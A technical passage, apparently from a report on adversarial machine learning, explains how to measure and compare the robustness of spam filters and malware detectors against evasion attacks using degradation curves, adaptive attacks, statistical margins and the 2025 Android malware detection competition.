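An attack can run correctly and still be the wrong attack for the classifier. Suppose a designer adds a spelling corrector to the eight-word filter that changes "che4p" back to "cheap" before the email is scored. An attacker who plans against the old filter wastes some of the allowed changes on misspellings that the corrector undoes, while one who adapts to the new filter only adds words.

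| Detection rate with the corrector | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Adapted attack | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The corrector helps, since P and S no longer get through at k = 3. But at k = 1 and k = 2, the old attack makes the filter look one change stronger than it is.

The same problem has affected many published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven seemed strong because ordinary attacks could not use their gradients. Attacks adapted to these defences broke six completely and one partly. One of the adapted attacks handles components that have no useful gradient, such as a step that cleans up an image. It runs the real component to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the component had left the input unchanged.

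*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this kind of work on thirteen more defences. Each attack began with reading the defence's paper and source code for reasons it might still be vulnerable. In most cases, the next steps were to write a loss that gradient descent could lower, choose a way to minimise it, and revise both after seeing where the attack got stuck. Pintor and colleagues note that the designers of these defences still overestimated their robustness, even though the defences came out after the 2019 guide.

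A tester has to adapt the attack to each classifier, taking into account any spelling corrector, second detector or random element it has. Designers are badly placed to attack their own defences, since they have to try their hardest to break something they want to work. It helps to publish the code and the trained model so that others can try as well.

### Malware defences tested again in 2025

In May 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight Android malware detectors with σ-binary, their attack for yes-or-no features. They randomly divided 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, into training, validation and test sets. The detectors used the 10,000 most frequent features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned each attack's settings to each detector.

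The table covers an ordinary neural network and the three detectors that were hardest to evade, all of which were trained on attack samples. It gives detection rates, calculated as 100% minus the attack's success rate. For each detector, the "earlier" column uses whichever of six other attacks succeeded most often.

| Detector | Earlier attacks, no limit | σ-binary, no limit | σ-binary, k = 50 | σ-binary, k = 10 |
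|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| AT-rFGSM | 10.8% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 48.7% |
| AT-MaxMA | 7.4% | 3.4% | 34.8% | 76.7% |
| PAD-SMA | 20.1% | 5.4% | 10.2% | 63.7% |

PAD-SMA fell the most, from 20.1% to 5.4%. In earlier published tests, its accuracy was above 83% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Training on attack samples did help when the attack could make only a few changes. With ten changes, σ-binary reduced the ordinary network's detection rate to 5.3%, but AT-MaxMA still caught 76.7% of the malware.

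A tester who had used only PGD-ℓ1, one of the earlier attacks, could have wrongly concluded that AT-MaxMA was by far the strongest of the three classifiers. Its detection rate under that attack was 67%, compared with 31% for PAD-SMA and 20% for AT-rFGSM, but under σ-zero it had the lowest rate of the three. The comparison with less informed attackers would have exposed the problem. Mimicry, which makes malware resemble legitimate apps without using gradients, reduced AT-MaxMA's detection rate to 17%. An attack with full knowledge of the classifier should reduce the rate at least as much, so PGD-ℓ1 was too weak a test of AT-MaxMA.

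Adapting the attack to the defence also made a large difference for PAD-SMA, which has a second detector that looks for attack samples. The results in the table count an app as caught if either detector flags it. Only 3.3% of the malware got through when σ-binary targeted the first detector alone, but 94.6% did when it targeted both. For the other four detectors with a second stage, the same change raised the share that got through to 100%, from between 61% and 98%.

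Even the σ-binary figures are probably too high. PAD-SMA accepts about 90% of legitimate apps, so many vectors get past both of its detectors. If the attacker can change any feature without limit, every malicious vector can be turned into one of these, and the true detection rate is zero. Unless the set-up ruled out some of those changes, the remaining 5.4% were detected only because the search missed changes that would have worked. The report also gives 3,104 malicious test samples, but a fifth of the malicious apps would be about 2,300, and the difference is unexplained. This doesn't affect the comparison between attacks, which all used the same samples.

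### Combining several attacks

A successful evasion is valid whichever attack finds it, so the tester can run several attacks and keep the smallest change found for each sample. Choosing the single attack with the lowest detection curve instead can overestimate the detection rate. For example, if two attacks each get a different half of the malware past the classifier at k = 10, each curve shows a detection rate of 50%, but the true rate is 0%. The attacks should use different methods, because similar attacks tend to fail on the same samples.

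Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used this combined result to grade individual attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, all with the same limit on queries (forward and backward passes through the model). Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and five programming errors turned up along the way. For each model, they took the smallest change that any attack had found for each image and drew a curve from those. An attack's score, called its optimality, is

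(B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the combined curve)

where B is the model's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds within that budget scores 0, and one that always matches the best known change scores 1.

In the eight-word filter example, the exact curve reaches zero at k = 3, so B is 1 × 3 = 3. The area under the exact curve is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25, and the area under the faulty attack's curve is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5. The faulty attack's optimality is therefore (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2.25), or 67%, even though it finds the smallest change for three of the four messages. The best answer is exact in this example, but in AttackBench it is only the best that any of the attacks found, so a score of 100% does not mean that an attack has found the true worst case.

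In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-change attacks. Their procedure starts with no queries allocated and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack improves average optimality most per added query. They used 17 image classifiers to choose the combinations of attacks and 13 others to test them.

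For attacks that count changed features (L0), the procedure relied mainly on σ-zero. With 12,000 queries per image, it used 8,500 for σ-zero and 3,500 for two other attacks, PDPGD and FMN. Only 1,800 queries went to plain single runs, and the rest went to random restarts and to runs that steered the image towards a particular wrong class. On the 13 test models, the combination reached an optimality of 92.5% to 99.4% with 4,000 queries and 98.1% to 99.8% with 12,000.

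The 4,000-query version of the attack performed worst on the two models trained specifically against L0 attacks. Its optimality was about 91% and 93% on those, and at least 95.8% on each of the other 28. A weak search may therefore overstate the security of the classifiers that seem to resist this kind of attack best. Using fewer queries also changed the ranking. With 4,000, one of the two models came just ahead of a model trained against L1 attacks, but with 8,000 it was clearly behind.

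These results are for images, and someone testing malware detectors or spam filters can copy only part of the method. The attacks would need to round feature values to work on yes-or-no features, and targeting a particular wrong class doesn't help when there is only one. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not give faithful results for defences that hide their gradients. A reasonable combination for a security classifier would be a gradient attack with restarts, a search that uses no gradients, and an attack adapted to whatever defence the classifier has.

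Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to use fewer queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's after 12,000, they reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve further. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack from outside the pool might lower it a lot, as σ-binary did with PAD-SMA. The shortcut is a sensible way to decide where to use computing time, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is stronger.

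## Reading and comparing degradation curves

The shape of a degradation curve depends on both the classifier and how the tester measures performance. The studies of spam filters and PDF malware detectors discussed here use the detection rate, either at a fixed false positive rate or averaged over a range of them.

### Two measures of performance

To measure detection at a fixed false positive rate, the tester sets the threshold so that the classifier wrongly blocks a chosen share of legitimate samples, often 1%, and keeps that threshold as k increases. Zhang et al. and Rota Bulò et al. both use this measure at 1%.

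Every classifier in a comparison needs the same false positive rate, because a designer can make any filter harder to evade by blocking more legitimate mail. In the example with eight words and four messages, changing the constant from −1 to 0, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 1, raises the average minimum evasion count from 2.25 to 2.5 without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason, that classifiers with higher false positive rates may be easier to evade. That can be true of two classifiers that differ in other ways, but lowering the threshold of a single classifier never makes it easier to evade.

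The other measure comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. In both their 2010 and 2014 articles, Biggio and colleagues use the area under this curve for false positive rates of up to 10%:

AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

Here TP(FP) is the detection rate when the false positive rate is FP. A perfect classifier has an area of 0.1. Dividing the area by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range, so an area of 0.08 means an average of 80%. A classifier that guesses at random has an area of 0.005, or 5% on average. An attack can reduce the area below that, even to zero, meaning the filter misses all spam even with a threshold low enough to block a tenth of legitimate mail.

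The area is useful when the designer hasn't chosen a threshold yet, but it can be larger for the worse filter. Suppose one filter catches 60% of spam at false positive rates below 2% and 90% above that, while another catches 80% at every rate. The first has the larger area, 0.084 compared with 0.080. But few users would accept losing even 2% of their legitimate mail, and at a rate of 1% the second filter catches 80% of spam while the first catches only 60%. Once the designer knows what false positive rate users will accept, the detection rate at that rate is the better measure.

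### The curve as a count of changes

At a fixed threshold, the detection rate at budget k, written r(k), is the share of malicious samples whose minimum evasion count exceeds k. The drop from r(k − 1) to r(k) is therefore the share of samples that need exactly k changes to evade detection. The first budget at which r(k) is 50% or lower is the smallest that lets at least half of the samples evade detection.

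If there are N malicious samples and mᵢ is the minimum evasion count of sample i, adding up the detection rates at every budget gives the average count:

r(0) + r(1) + r(2) + … = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

This works because a sample with a count of 3 is still detected at k = 0, 1 and 2, so it contributes to the sum three times. For the four messages, the detection rates add up to 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25, which is also the average of the counts 3, 2, 1 and 3. The area under the curve, drawn as steps one unit wide, therefore equals the hardness of evasion. If the tester uses AUC₁₀% instead, dividing each value by 0.1 and adding the results gives the average count over the thresholds in the range.

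The average number of changes needed to evade a classifier depends on both its ordinary detection rate and its resistance to attack, because samples it misses without any attack count as 0. If a spam filter misses 20% of spam without an attack and the attacker needs five changes to get each remaining email through, the average is 4. The average is also 4 for a filter that catches all unmodified spam but misses each email after four changes.

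The average number of changes needed to evade the filter is also a poor summary when some samples can never evade it. If spammers can only add words, two of the four messages never get through, so the average is infinite. A tester who stops at some largest budget K gets a finite number, the average with every count capped at K + 1. This is 2.75 for K = 3 and 5.75 for K = 9, although the filter is the same and the curve is flat from k = 2 onwards. It is clearer to report that half the messages never get through and that the other half need 1.5 changes on average.

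### Drops, plateaus and crossings

A steep drop means that many samples have the same minimum evasion count. One possible cause is that the classifier relies on a few features with large weights, which the tester can check by finding the features the attack changed most often. Another is that the test set contains many copies of one message. If a thousand emails come from the same spam campaign, they will probably all get through at about the same budget, and the drop will reflect one weakness counted a thousand times.

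A plateau means that no samples have counts in that range. If the curve falls again after the plateau, the malicious class probably contains an easy group and a hard group, such as short and long emails. Separate curves for the two groups would be more informative.

Curves can also cross, in which case neither classifier is better at every budget. In an invented example, every spam email needs five changes to get past filter C. Half need only one change to get past filter D, and the other half need 13.

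| Detection rate | k = 0 | k = 1 to 4 | k = 5 to 12 | k = 13 | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter C | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Filter D | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 7 |

A designer who expects spammers to change two or three words should choose filter C, even though filter D has the higher average. Averaging over all budgets counts k = 12 as much as k = 1, even if no spammer would make 12 changes.

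The curves of real classifiers also cross. Rota Bulò and colleagues trained support vector machines against a simulated attacker, with both sides choosing their moves partly at random. They compared this method with an ordinary support vector machine and two other methods that anticipate attacks. On PDF malware, their method and one of the others, InvarSVM, performed significantly better under attack than the remaining two but detected slightly less malware without an attack. They chose every method's settings to maximise the area under the degradation curve on a separate validation set. Settings that do worse at k = 0 can still maximise this area if their gains at larger budgets outweigh the loss.

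A designer can set an explicit limit on this loss. Zhang and colleagues devised a way of choosing features that considers both accuracy and how hard the classifier is to evade, with a parameter λ that sets the weight given to evasion. They accepted a loss of up to one percentage point of detection in the absence of an attack, and looked for the largest λ that stayed within this limit. For the spam filter they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose 0.5. The one-point limit is a judgement about what users will tolerate, but stating it shows readers how much detection the designer was willing to give up for security.

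### Eight spam filters

In the 2014 spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues wanted to choose a filter for the TREC 2007 mail, which contains 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. They used 10,000 emails for training and 10,000 later ones for testing. They trained two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They kept the words that were most informative about whether a training email was spam.

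Without an attack, the eight filters had very similar AUC₁₀% values, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under the worst-case attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every budget. The choice was easy because its curve crossed none of the others.

Biggio and colleagues don't explain why this filter did best. A larger vocabulary gives the attacker more innocent words to add, but it also lets training spread the weight over more words, so each change has less effect. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which cutting the number of features made a classifier easier to evade, sometimes without reducing its accuracy on unmodified data. The designer has to measure which effect is stronger for a particular filter.

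The experiment supports choosing that filter over the other seven for that mail and that attacker. It is weaker evidence about logistic regression or large vocabularies in general, because the eight curves come from a single split of one collection. It also does not show that the filter was secure, since all eight filters missed every spam email after 30 to 50 changes.

### Ensembles and evenly spread weights

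The 2010 experiments tested Kolcz and Teo's idea that linear filters with evenly spread weights are harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues measured how evenly a filter spreads its weight with a number that they call E. To compute it, the tester sorts the n weights by absolute value, largest first, and finds the share of the total held by the j largest:

F(j) = (sum of the j largest absolute weights) / (sum of all absolute weights)

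E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and 0 if a single feature has all the weight. For the six-word filters at the start of the report, E is 0.75 for filter A and 0.89 for filter B. Filter B is also harder to evade, with an average count of 2 compared with 1.33 for filter A.

Biggio and colleagues tried to raise E by combining 5, 10 or 20 linear classifiers into an ensemble. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample of the training emails, drawn with replacement. In the random subspace method, each member trains on all the emails but uses only a random subset of the features. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores, so the ensemble is equivalent to a single linear classifier whose weights are the averages of the members' weights. It therefore runs as fast as one classifier, and sorting the weights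 still gives the exact worst-case attack.

The experiments on the TREC 2007 mail used two kinds of filter. The first used 20,000 words as features. The second was SpamAssassin 3.2.5, a widely used filter that runs several hundred yes-or-no tests on each email, such as whether its header is malformed, and adds up the weights of the tests that are positive. About half the tests were never positive on this mail, which left 549. SpamAssassin's developers set the default weights by training a linear classifier and then adjusting the weights by hand, because they didn't think the learned ones were reliable enough. The table gives the range of results over the ensemble sizes and settings. The last column compares each ensemble with a single classifier of the same type, and the default weights with the two single classifiers.

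| Filter | AUC₁₀% without attack | E | Resistance to the worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words, logistic regression** | 0.0994 | 0.309 | |
| with bagging | 0.0996–0.0997 | 0.330–0.346 | always better |
| with random subspaces | 0.0996 | 0.258–0.342 | slightly better, except with 5 members |
| **Words, support vector machine** | 0.0993 | 0.233 | |
| with bagging | 0.0995–0.0997 | 0.252–0.274 | always better |
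| with random subspaces | 0.0992–0.0994 | 0.192–0.251 | never better |
| **SpamAssassin, default weights** | 0.0974 | 0.601 | much better |
| **SpamAssassin, logistic regression** | 0.0984 | 0.200 | |
| with bagging | 0.0977–0.0983 | 0.190–0.206 | about the same |
| with random subspaces | 0.0971–0.0983 | 0.213–0.287 | almost always better |
| **SpamAssassin, support vector machine** | 0.0983 | 0.147 | |
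| with bagging | 0.0983–0.0985 | 0.126–0.162 | about the same |
| with random subspaces | 0.0952–0.0982 | 0.177–0.434 | almost always better |

In most cases, the filters with more even weights were also harder to evade. The exception was the support vector machine with words as features, where random subspaces sometimes made the weights slightly more even but never made the filter harder to evade.

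Random subspaces worked better than bagging on SpamAssassin, probably because only nine of the 549 tests separated spam from legitimate mail very well. All nine depend on a text classifier built into SpamAssassin. A single classifier gives these tests most of the weight. Bagging trains every member of the ensemble on all nine, but the random subspace method trains some members on few or none of them, so those members have to rely on the other tests.

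SpamAssassin's default weights were by far the most even, but they missed more spam without an attack, by a margin that is easy to underestimate from the areas. Their area of 0.0974 means that they miss 2.6% of spam on average, while logistic regression misses 1.6%. Users of the default weights would therefore see about 60% more spam until spammers started to adapt. At large budgets, some of the random subspace ensembles resisted attack at least as well as the default weights.

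The default weights also lost their lead when the attacker knew less. The two single classifiers did about as well as the default weights against an attacker with a partly shuffled list of weights, and better against one with a completely shuffled list. This is likely because an attacker who picks at random wastes most changes on unimportant tests when a few tests have most of the weight, whereas every helpful change does some damage when all the tests matter about equally. Spreading the weight therefore protects mainly against attackers who know the weights.

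The attacker's knowledge made a large difference to the word filters too. Against logistic regression, alone or in an ensemble, an attacker with the correct list brought AUC₁₀% down to 0.08 with fewer than 20 changes per email, while an attacker with the shuffled list needed more than 400. A budget of 50 changes therefore defeats the filter completely in one test and does little harm in the other, so every curve should be labeled with what the attacker knows.

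#### Can weight evenness replace the attack?

E takes almost no time to compute, so designers would find it convenient to use instead of simulating attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and comparing E with hardness of evasion. To their surprise, the correlation was almost zero. They suggest that E fails because it is computed from the weights alone, without the data.

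For example, suppose filter B gets a seventh word, "lottery", with a weight of +6, and none of the three spam emails contains it. The attacker gains nothing, because there is no "lottery" to hide and adding it would only raise the score. The average count stays at 2, but E falls from 0.89 to 0.56, so filter B now wrongly appears easier to evade than filter A when judged by E.

The 2010 results point the other way, and so does the spam test by Rota Bulò and colleagues, in which only the two methods with more uniform weights resisted attack better than an ordinary support vector machine. These studies changed the learning method and kept the task the same. Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers that each had a very small training set, so much of the variation in E may have been noise. It seems reasonable to aim for even weights in training and to rely on a simulated attack to find out whether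 they helped.

All these filters are old. They score an email by adding up weights for words or simple tests, and the mail dates from 2007. The experiments are still useful examples of how to compare classifiers, but their figures are weak evidence about the filters that mail providers use now.

### How precise is a curve?

A detection rate measured on a sample of malware or spam has a margin of error. If the N malicious samples are independent draws from the population that the tester cares about, the 95% margin for a detection rate p is about

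1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The intrusion data in the 2014 article contain 205 malicious samples. A detection rate of 50% measured on these samples has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 44% or 56%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. If two thirds of the emails in the 2014 spam test were spam, as in the whole collection, the margin at 50% would be 1.2 points.

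The formula fails at the ends of the curve, where it gives a margin of zero. If the classifier catches none of 205 attack samples, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The margin is also too small if the samples are not independent. When 205 intrusions come from a few tools, and the traffic from any one tool is similar, the effective number of samples is closer to the number of tools.

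A degradation curve can be smooth but imprecise, because every point is computed from the same malicious samples. If the test set happens to contain spam that is unusually hard to disguise, the whole curve will be too high.

The threshold also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of legitimate samples. Each of Zhang and colleagues' PDF tests used 500 test files, about 240 of which would have been legitimate. A false positive rate of 1% then means that two or three legitimate files are flagged, so a single unusual file can move the threshold and the entire curve with it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the large variation in detection rates between repetitions to small training sets and a more flexible classifier, but the small number of legitimate files may also have contributed.

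### Comparing two classifiers on the same samples

Two classifiers can differ reliably even when their margins of error overlap. If both face attacks on the same original samples, the tester can compare them using only the samples that one catches and the other misses.

Suppose that at k = 5 one detector catches 113 of 205 malicious samples (55%) and another catches 103 (50%). Each rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference looks like it could be due to chance. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

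| | Only the first catches it | Only the second catches it | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors mostly agree | 12 | 2 | 4.9 points | ±3.5 points |
| Detectors often disagree | 60 | 50 | 4.9 points | ±10.0 points |

If b samples get past only the second detector and c get past only the first, the margin is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N. In the first case, the first detector catches 12 of the 14 samples on which the two disagree. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen only about 1.3% of the time, by McNemar's test. In the second case, the split of 60 to 50 could easily be due to chance.

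Minimum evasion counts allow the same comparison over the whole curve. For each sample, the tester subtracts one classifier's count from the other's, and the average difference equals the difference in area between the two curves. The three emails have counts of 2, 1 and 1 against filter A and 3, 2 and 1 against filter B, so evading B takes one more change for two of the emails and the same number for the third. The tester can also draw many new sets of N samples from the list of counts, with replacement, and recompute both curves each time to see how much the difference varies. This takes little computing time because the attacks don't need to be rerun.

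#### Training more than once

These margins apply to particular trained classifiers, so a designer can use them to choose between two finished filters. To learn whether one learning method usually produces better filters than another, the designer also has to train several classifiers with each method, because the results vary with the training data and any random choices during training.

The 2010 experiments trained each ensemble five times. In one SpamAssassin set-up, an ensemble of five support vector machines, each using 80% of the features, had an average E of 0.186, compared with 0.147 for a single support vector machine. The standard deviation over the five runs was 0.063, larger than the difference, so a single run could easily have reversed the ranking. All five runs used the same training and test emails, so their spread reflects the random choices made in building the ensemble,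 but not how results would vary with different emails.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the spam experiment five times and the PDF experiment ten times, drawing new training and test samples each time. They tested at the 95% level whether their feature selection method performed differently from the traditional one. For spam, the two methods did not differ significantly without an attack, but the new one was significantly better at every budget above zero. For PDF files, few of the differences were significant when the attacker had full knowledge. When the attacker had only a surrogate classifier, the new method was significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 keywords as features, except at budgets of up to three added keywords.

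Random samples from the same collection overlap, so repetitions that use them are not fully independent, and significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. In the spam tests by Rota Bulò and colleagues, for example, each training set was a random 1,000 of the same 5,000 emails, so any two would share about a fifth of their emails. A tester who checks 20 budgets separately also has more chances of finding a significant difference by luck. Naming one or two budgets in advance as the main comparison avoids most of that problem.

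### Fixing the range before seeing the results

When curves cross, the choice of range can decide which classifier scores higher. If the tester adds up the detection rates of filters C and D from k = 0 to k = 4, the totals are 5 for C and 3 for D. If the range extends to k = 12, the totals are 5 for C and 7 for D. The totals are equal when the range ends at k = 8, so a tester who picks the range after seeing the curves can make either filter come out ahead.

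The tester should therefore choose the range based on the description of the attacker and write it down, along with the false positive rate and the main measure, before running the attacks on the test set. A tester who has to explore a wide range first should do so on validation samples. The published plot can extend beyond the chosen range, as long as the comparison between classifiers uses only that range.

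## A current application: Android malware detectors

In 2025, a public competition ran this kind of test on several Android malware detectors, using the same data and attacks for all of them. It measured detection with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features. In a separate track, the attacks altered the apps themselves.

### The Drebin features

Most of these detectors describe Android apps using Drebin, a method that Arp and colleagues introduced in 2014. Drebin examines an app without running it and lists its contents as text strings.

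| Source | What the features record |
|---|---|
| Manifest (the file in which an app declares what it needs) | hardware, requested permissions, components such as screens and background services, and the system messages the app responds to |
| Program code | calls to restricted or suspicious system functions, permissions the code uses, and network addresses |

Each distinct string is a yes-or-no feature. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports 1,461,078 of them in the competition's training apps. A single app has far fewer, with a median of 199 in the Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues studied.

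The attacker is mostly limited to adding features. Malware still works if it requests a permission it never uses or declares a component that never runs, but it stops working if it loses a permission it needs. Some features can be disguised, for example by renaming a component, so the competition's feature-space attack allows removals for some types of feature and only additions for the rest.

The original Drebin detector is a linear support vector machine, though "Drebin" can also mean the features. In 2017, Demontis and colleagues showed that careful changes to malware could badly reduce the share of it that this detector caught. They proposed SecSVM, a linear detector that spreads its weight more evenly over the features, as Kolcz and Teo had proposed for spam filters. SecSVM and the original Drebin detector were the competition's two baselines.

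### The competition and its results

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari set up the competition as part of ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI. It took place at the IEEE's SaTML conference in April 2025. The training set had 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The test set for the two attack tracks had newer apps, from 2020 to 2022, of which 5,000 were legitimate and 1,250 malicious.

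In *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), an app counts as legitimate if no scanner on VirusTotal flags it, and as malicious if more than ten do. This leaves out apps that one to ten scanners flag, which are probably the hardest to classify, so ordinary detection rates may be somewhat higher than they would be in an app market.

In Track 1, a detector must first show that it wrongly flags no more than 1% of the legitimate test apps. The organisers then try to get each malicious app labelled legitimate by making at most 25, 50 or 100 changes to its feature vector. They use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of changes drawn from features of legitimate apps. It keeps the sets that most lower the detector's score, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process. The attacker knows the features and can query the detector without limit, but cannot see inside it.

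The table gives detection rates. The last four detectors were not entered in the competition, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested them in the same way.

| Detector | False positive rate | k = 0 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB (two versions, same results) | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
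| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| *Not entered:* wAdvNet | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| *Not entered:* XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Not entered:* random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| *Not entered:* SAdvNet | 1.70% (over the limit) | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on new data in stages, with a method designed to preserve its earlier correct answers. wAdvNet and SAdvNet are the two networks inside DeepTrust.

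Ordinary testing puts Drebin only one percentage point behind DeepTrust, but with 25 changes Drebin caught only 6 of the 1,250 malicious apps, while DeepTrust caught 541. With 100 changes (k = 100), DeepTrust caught 19.9%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so its lead over SecSVM is far too large to be sampling error. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues correctly describe this lead as an improvement of 266%, but DeepTrust still missed four out of five malicious apps.

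The detectors had different false positive rates, which makes their detection rates harder to compare. DeepTrust wrongly flagged 49 legitimate apps, one fewer than the limit, while SecSVM flagged 22 and Drebin 18. Lowering the other detectors' thresholds until they also flagged 49 would have raised their detection rates, though probably not enough to match DeepTrust's. The comparison also covered few detectors, and groups that included the competition's organisers had developed three of them, SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT.

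The curves are upper bounds on worst-case detection, because a genetic algorithm can miss the best attack. SecSVM, SVM-CB and Drebin are linear, so a tester could compute their exact curves by sorting the weights. Scano and colleagues ran a feature-space attack that used the weights of a SecSVM detector. With a budget of 50, all 100 of their malicious apps evaded detection, after an average of 6.2 changes. In the competition, SecSVM's detection rate at that budget was still 10.6%. The two tests used different apps and feature sets, and may have had different rules on removing features, but the gap suggests that the competition's attack missed some evasions.

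### Ranking at one budget

Track 1 ranks detectors by their detection rate at k = 100. The rates at k = 50, 25 and 0 only break ties, in that order. This favours detectors that still detect malware after large changes, even if they are poor at detecting unmodified malware.

If the random forest had entered, it would have ranked just above SVM-CB, because it caught 31 apps at k = 100 and SVM-CB caught 29. That difference could easily be chance. The random forest also missed 46% of undisguised malware, compared with 25% for SVM-CB, and few designers would give up more than a quarter of their ordinary detections to catch two more apps under an extreme attack.

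The budget also affects the ranking of the official entries. C-PCT is slightly ahead of SVM-CB at k = 25, but at k = 100 it detects 3 apps and SVM-CB detects 29. DeepTrust, however, has the highest detection rate of the eligible detectors at every budget in the table.

A hundred changes is a lot for an app with about 200 features, though adding that many is possible because a single piece of added code can introduce many features at once. A designer who expects attackers to change fewer features would learn more from testing budgets between 1 and 25. Most of these detectors lost nearly all their detections in that range, but the competition took no measurements there.

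### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust contains two neural networks trained on attack samples. SAdvNet trains on stronger attacks, with up to 100 changed features, and wAdvNet on weaker ones, with up to 75. For each batch of training apps, the algorithm uses the gradient to find the features whose change would most increase the network's error. It changes those features, up to the limit, and updates the network on the altered samples. It repeats this ten times for SAdvNet and twice for wAdvNet.

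SAdvNet also learns from softened labels. A random forest first estimates the probability that each training app is malicious, and the new label is the average of that estimate and the true label. For example, a malicious app (label 1) that the forest scores at 0.6 gets a label of 0.8. This discourages the network from making overconfident predictions.

To classify an app, DeepTrust goes through a fixed sequence:

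1. If SAdvNet gives the app a score of 0.78 or more, label it malicious.
2. Otherwise, if wAdvNet gives it 0.5 or more, label it malicious.
3. Otherwise, run an anomaly detector that has learned what legitimate apps look like inside wAdvNet. If its output is 0.5 or more, presumably meaning that the app looks normal, label the app legitimate.
4. Otherwise, go back to SAdvNet's score and label the app malicious if it is 0.5 or more.

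An attacker therefore has to evade both networks. Averaging their scores would be a weaker defense, because a very low score from one could offset a high score from the other.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the sequence also makes the detector unpredictable, because the attacker does not know which network produced the final score. Suppose, for example, that a change lowers SAdvNet's score from 0.80 to 0.76, while wAdvNet's score is 0.95. The attacker sees DeepTrust's output rise from 0.80 to 0.95, so the genetic algorithm would probably discard the change, even though it brought the app closer to evading detection.

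An attacker with a copy of DeepTrust could run the networks separately and lower both scores at once. In the 2025 retests of malware defences, attacks on PAD-SMA succeeded far more often when they targeted both of its detectors. The competition's attack uses only the final score, so DeepTrust's detection rates may be well above the worst case.

#### What the ablations support

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace parts of a system to see what each part contributes. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues combined an ordinary neural network with each of several more robust ones, either in sequence or by averaging their scores. They relaxed the 1% limit on false positives for these tests. The table shows results for two networks trained on attack samples with up to 75 or 100 changes.

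| Detector | False positive rate | k = 0 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Robust network (75) alone | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| averaged with the ordinary one | 0.5% | 79.6% | 21.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| in sequence with the ordinary one | 1.7% | 85.0% | 40.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| Robust network (100) alone | 1.6% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
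| averaged with the ordinary one | 0.4% | 77.5% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| in sequence with the ordinary one | 1.2% | 82.2% | 37.1% | 21.1% | 10.4% |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude that sequences are consistently more robust than single networks, but in the table the second robust network caught slightly more malware on its own at k = 25. A bigger problem is that detection at k = 25 rises almost in step with the false positive rate, so the sequences may do better than the averages largely because they flag more apps of every kind.

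The comparison between DeepTrust and SAdvNet is better evidence for the sequence. DeepTrust had fewer false positives than SAdvNet alone (0.98% versus 1.70%) and detected more malware at k = 50 and k = 100. A lower threshold can't explain both results, but they might have occurred because the attack's search was misled.

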